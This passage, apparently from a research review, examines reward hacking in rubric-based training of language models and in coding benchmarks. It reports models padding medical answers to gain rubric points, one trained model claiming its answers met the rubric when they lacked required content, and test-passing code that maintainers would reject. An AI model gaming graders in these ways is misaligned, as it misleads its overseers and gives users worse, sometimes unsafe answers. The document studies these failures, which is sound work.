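| Reward | AlpacaEval wins | AlpacaEval wins, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30.0% | 28.2% | 50.0% |
| Mark without a rubric | 42.2% | 26.9% | 51.0% |
| Fixed rubric people wrote | 46.4% | 28.0% | 52.4% |
| Fixed rubric plus general rules | 44.4% | 30.3% | 53.8% |
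| Criteria added during training | 55.0% | 30.4% | 56.5% |

The fixed rubric raised the AlpacaEval win rate by 16 points, but the gain disappeared after adjusting for length. Adding criteria during training did improve the adjusted win rate, but by much less than the unadjusted one, and it was hardly better than adding the same general rules to every rubric. Another version, which compared the policy with the original model, did slightly better at 31.5 per cent.

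Revision can also lose criteria that worked, as when GPT-4 dropped the low-torso penalty for the running humanoid. *AMARIS* (2026) guards against this with anchor criteria that revisions cannot change. It also records lessons from earlier revisions. One sample lesson in its prompt is that a criterion for wit is prone to "sarcasm hacks".

### Higher scores and worse answers

An answer can get an undeserved score because the grader misapplies the rubric or because the rubric is incomplete. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separate these causes in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained the same small model with either a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B, and had three leading models check the grades. The rubrics came from *RubricHub* (2026), a collection of about 110,000 rubrics generated by language models.

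At regular intervals, the researchers examined the criteria that the grader newly judged the policy to have met. With the weak grader on medical questions, the share of these criteria that all three checking models rejected rose from 39 to 65 per cent during training. With the stronger grader, it stayed between 15 and 21 per cent. A common error was accepting an answer that met only half of a two-part criterion.

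Using a stronger grader did not solve the second problem. When the three models judged medical answers with the rubric, they preferred the trained model on 85.8 per cent of questions, but without it they preferred the untrained model on 78.4 per cent. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07, while factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

Mahmoud and colleagues attribute the decline to what the rubrics reward. About 90 per cent of the weight was for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and under 9 per cent was for being correct or leaving something out. The evidence is a correlation from one training run per setting, so it does not prove that this imbalance caused the decline.

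*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes more of the problem to adding up the points. If every criterion earns points separately, a model can make up for a missing emergency referral with several easy pieces of advice. The researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical questions and measured how the reward changed on a 100-point scale. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it.

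They then trained a model on the sum and used separate criteria from physicians to test whether its answers were appropriate for the patient. The trained model answered the message "My baby has a fever" with nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria.

The alternatives below keep every criterion unless the table notes a change. "Coverage" is the HealthBench score on criteria specific to each question, and "appropriateness" is the score on the physicians' separate criteria.

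| Training | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Sum of separate criteria | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Sum, with half the length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Groups of criteria that count only if all are met | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Rewritten groups, with conditions that cancel a group's points | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| One mark for the whole rubric | 34.9 | 36.7 |

Shorter answers hardly helped, so length alone does not explain the loss. Grouping the criteria recovered about a third of the loss, and the full method recovered about 38 per cent. Giving a single mark for the whole rubric, which did best in Gunjal and colleagues' 2025 study, worked just as well in medicine. But in science, only the full method recovered much of the loss.

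Every trained version in the table still scored far below the untrained model on appropriateness, so the way the points are combined explains only part of the decline. The incomplete criteria that Mahmoud and colleagues describe may explain much of the rest.

The decline is not universal, since appropriateness on writing tasks rose by 16 points in the same experiments. *Autorubric* (2026) trained a model on expert criteria for following instructions, and the rubric score rose from 0.756 to 0.795 while answers became a third shorter. That test had only 81 questions and was also used to choose the best version of the model, so the gain may be somewhat overstated. Still, a rubric that mostly checks precise instructions gives a model less incentive to pad its answers.

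### Code that passes its tests

Automatic tests create a similar gap in programming. In the SWE-bench Verified benchmark, an AI agent tries to fix a real problem in an open-source project, and the fix counts as successful if it passes the tests. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked whether the people who maintain such projects would accept these fixes. According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 AI-generated contributions.

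In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR found that maintainers would not have accepted about half of the fixes that passed the tests, even after it adjusted for inconsistency in maintainers' decisions. This shows a gap between the metric and what maintainers want, but it isn't evidence that the agents exploited the tests. METR also notes that the agents, unlike human developers, had no chance to respond to reviewers' comments.

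The fixes came from agents released between mid-2024 and mid-to-late 2025, so the figure probably understates what current agents can do. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) describes fast progress since then. The developer Miguel de Icaza writes in *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions* (2026) that AI fixes to one open-source project went from plainly wrong to roughly right over the past year.

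### Searching for rewards that improve reasoning

Eureka's loop can also search for reward functions to train a language model. In *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning*, Ahmadi, Sharif and Banad (2026) had the model Kimi K2 write ten reward functions in each of five rounds. They used each function to train a small model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, on school maths problems. Kimi K2 then received a ranking of the results and wrote the next ten. All the training runs also used three basic rewards for correct answers and formatting.

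The basic rewards alone gave 43.8 per cent accuracy. Adding the best single discovered reward raised this to 64.9 per cent, and adding a set of five instead raised it to 66.0 per cent. The set averaged 64.6 per cent over three training runs, so the gain over the basic rewards is much larger than the variation between runs. The paper mainly reports F1 scores, which were 0.609 for the basic rewards and 0.795 for the best set. It defines F1 as 2a/(1 + a), where a is accuracy, so both measures rank the rewards in the same order.

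The evidence for the search is weaker. Average F1 rose only from 0.596 in the first round to 0.632 in the last, so a typical reward added little and most of the benefit came from picking the best. Ahmadi and colleagues ranked the rewards on the same test questions they used for the final results, which tends to inflate the winners' scores. They also compared their sets with one random draw of five rewards, which produced 2.4 per cent accuracy. But that draw included a reward that had reduced accuracy to about 3 per cent on its own, so the result is weak evidence of how an average set would perform.

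The best single reward gives 3 points for writing at least three lines of reasoning, whatever the lines contain, so a model could earn it by padding. Ahmadi and colleagues checked for this and found that correct answers had more lines than wrong ones (6.5 against 5.5) and more arithmetic, which is evidence against simple padding. The separate reward for correct answers probably helped to prevent it.

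### How far the comparison with robots goes

Coarse criteria cause a similar problem for language models as for robots. Answers of different quality can tie at full marks, as the peg-lifting policies tied on success rate. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), all eight answers in a group got full marks on 41.2 per cent of prompts at one stage of training, so the rubric could no longer separate good answers from better ones on those prompts. Answers that meet different criteria can also tie because the reward keeps only the total score, as Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) note in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*.

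When scores do differ, training favours the padded answer for the same reason that Eureka's search favours a crouched runner. People also revise rubrics much as they revised the humanoid's reward. They added the rule against praise, like the penalty for a low torso, after seeing what the policy had learned to do.

Measurement is harder with text than with simulated robots. A simulator gives the exact height of a robot's torso, which a programmer can use to check a judge's opinion of the robot's posture. A program can count the words in an answer or run its code, but it has no comparable way to measure "understated emotion". A text grader does have the advantage of receiving the whole answer, whereas a VLM judging a robot receives only a sample of frames.

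The policy and the grader are also both language models, so an answer can include an argument for its own score, whereas a robot can mislead its judge only through its movements. In *OPD Before RL*, one trained model increasingly wrote that its answers satisfied the rubric even when they lacked the required derivation, and the grader could give those answers high marks.

Graders can also miss the same problems. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, a judge from the same model family as the training grader found a smaller decline in the quality of medical answers than an outside judge did. Outside judges can also disagree. On science questions, without a rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model's answers in 1.2 per cent of comparisons, while GPT-5.6-luna preferred them in 90.3 per cent.
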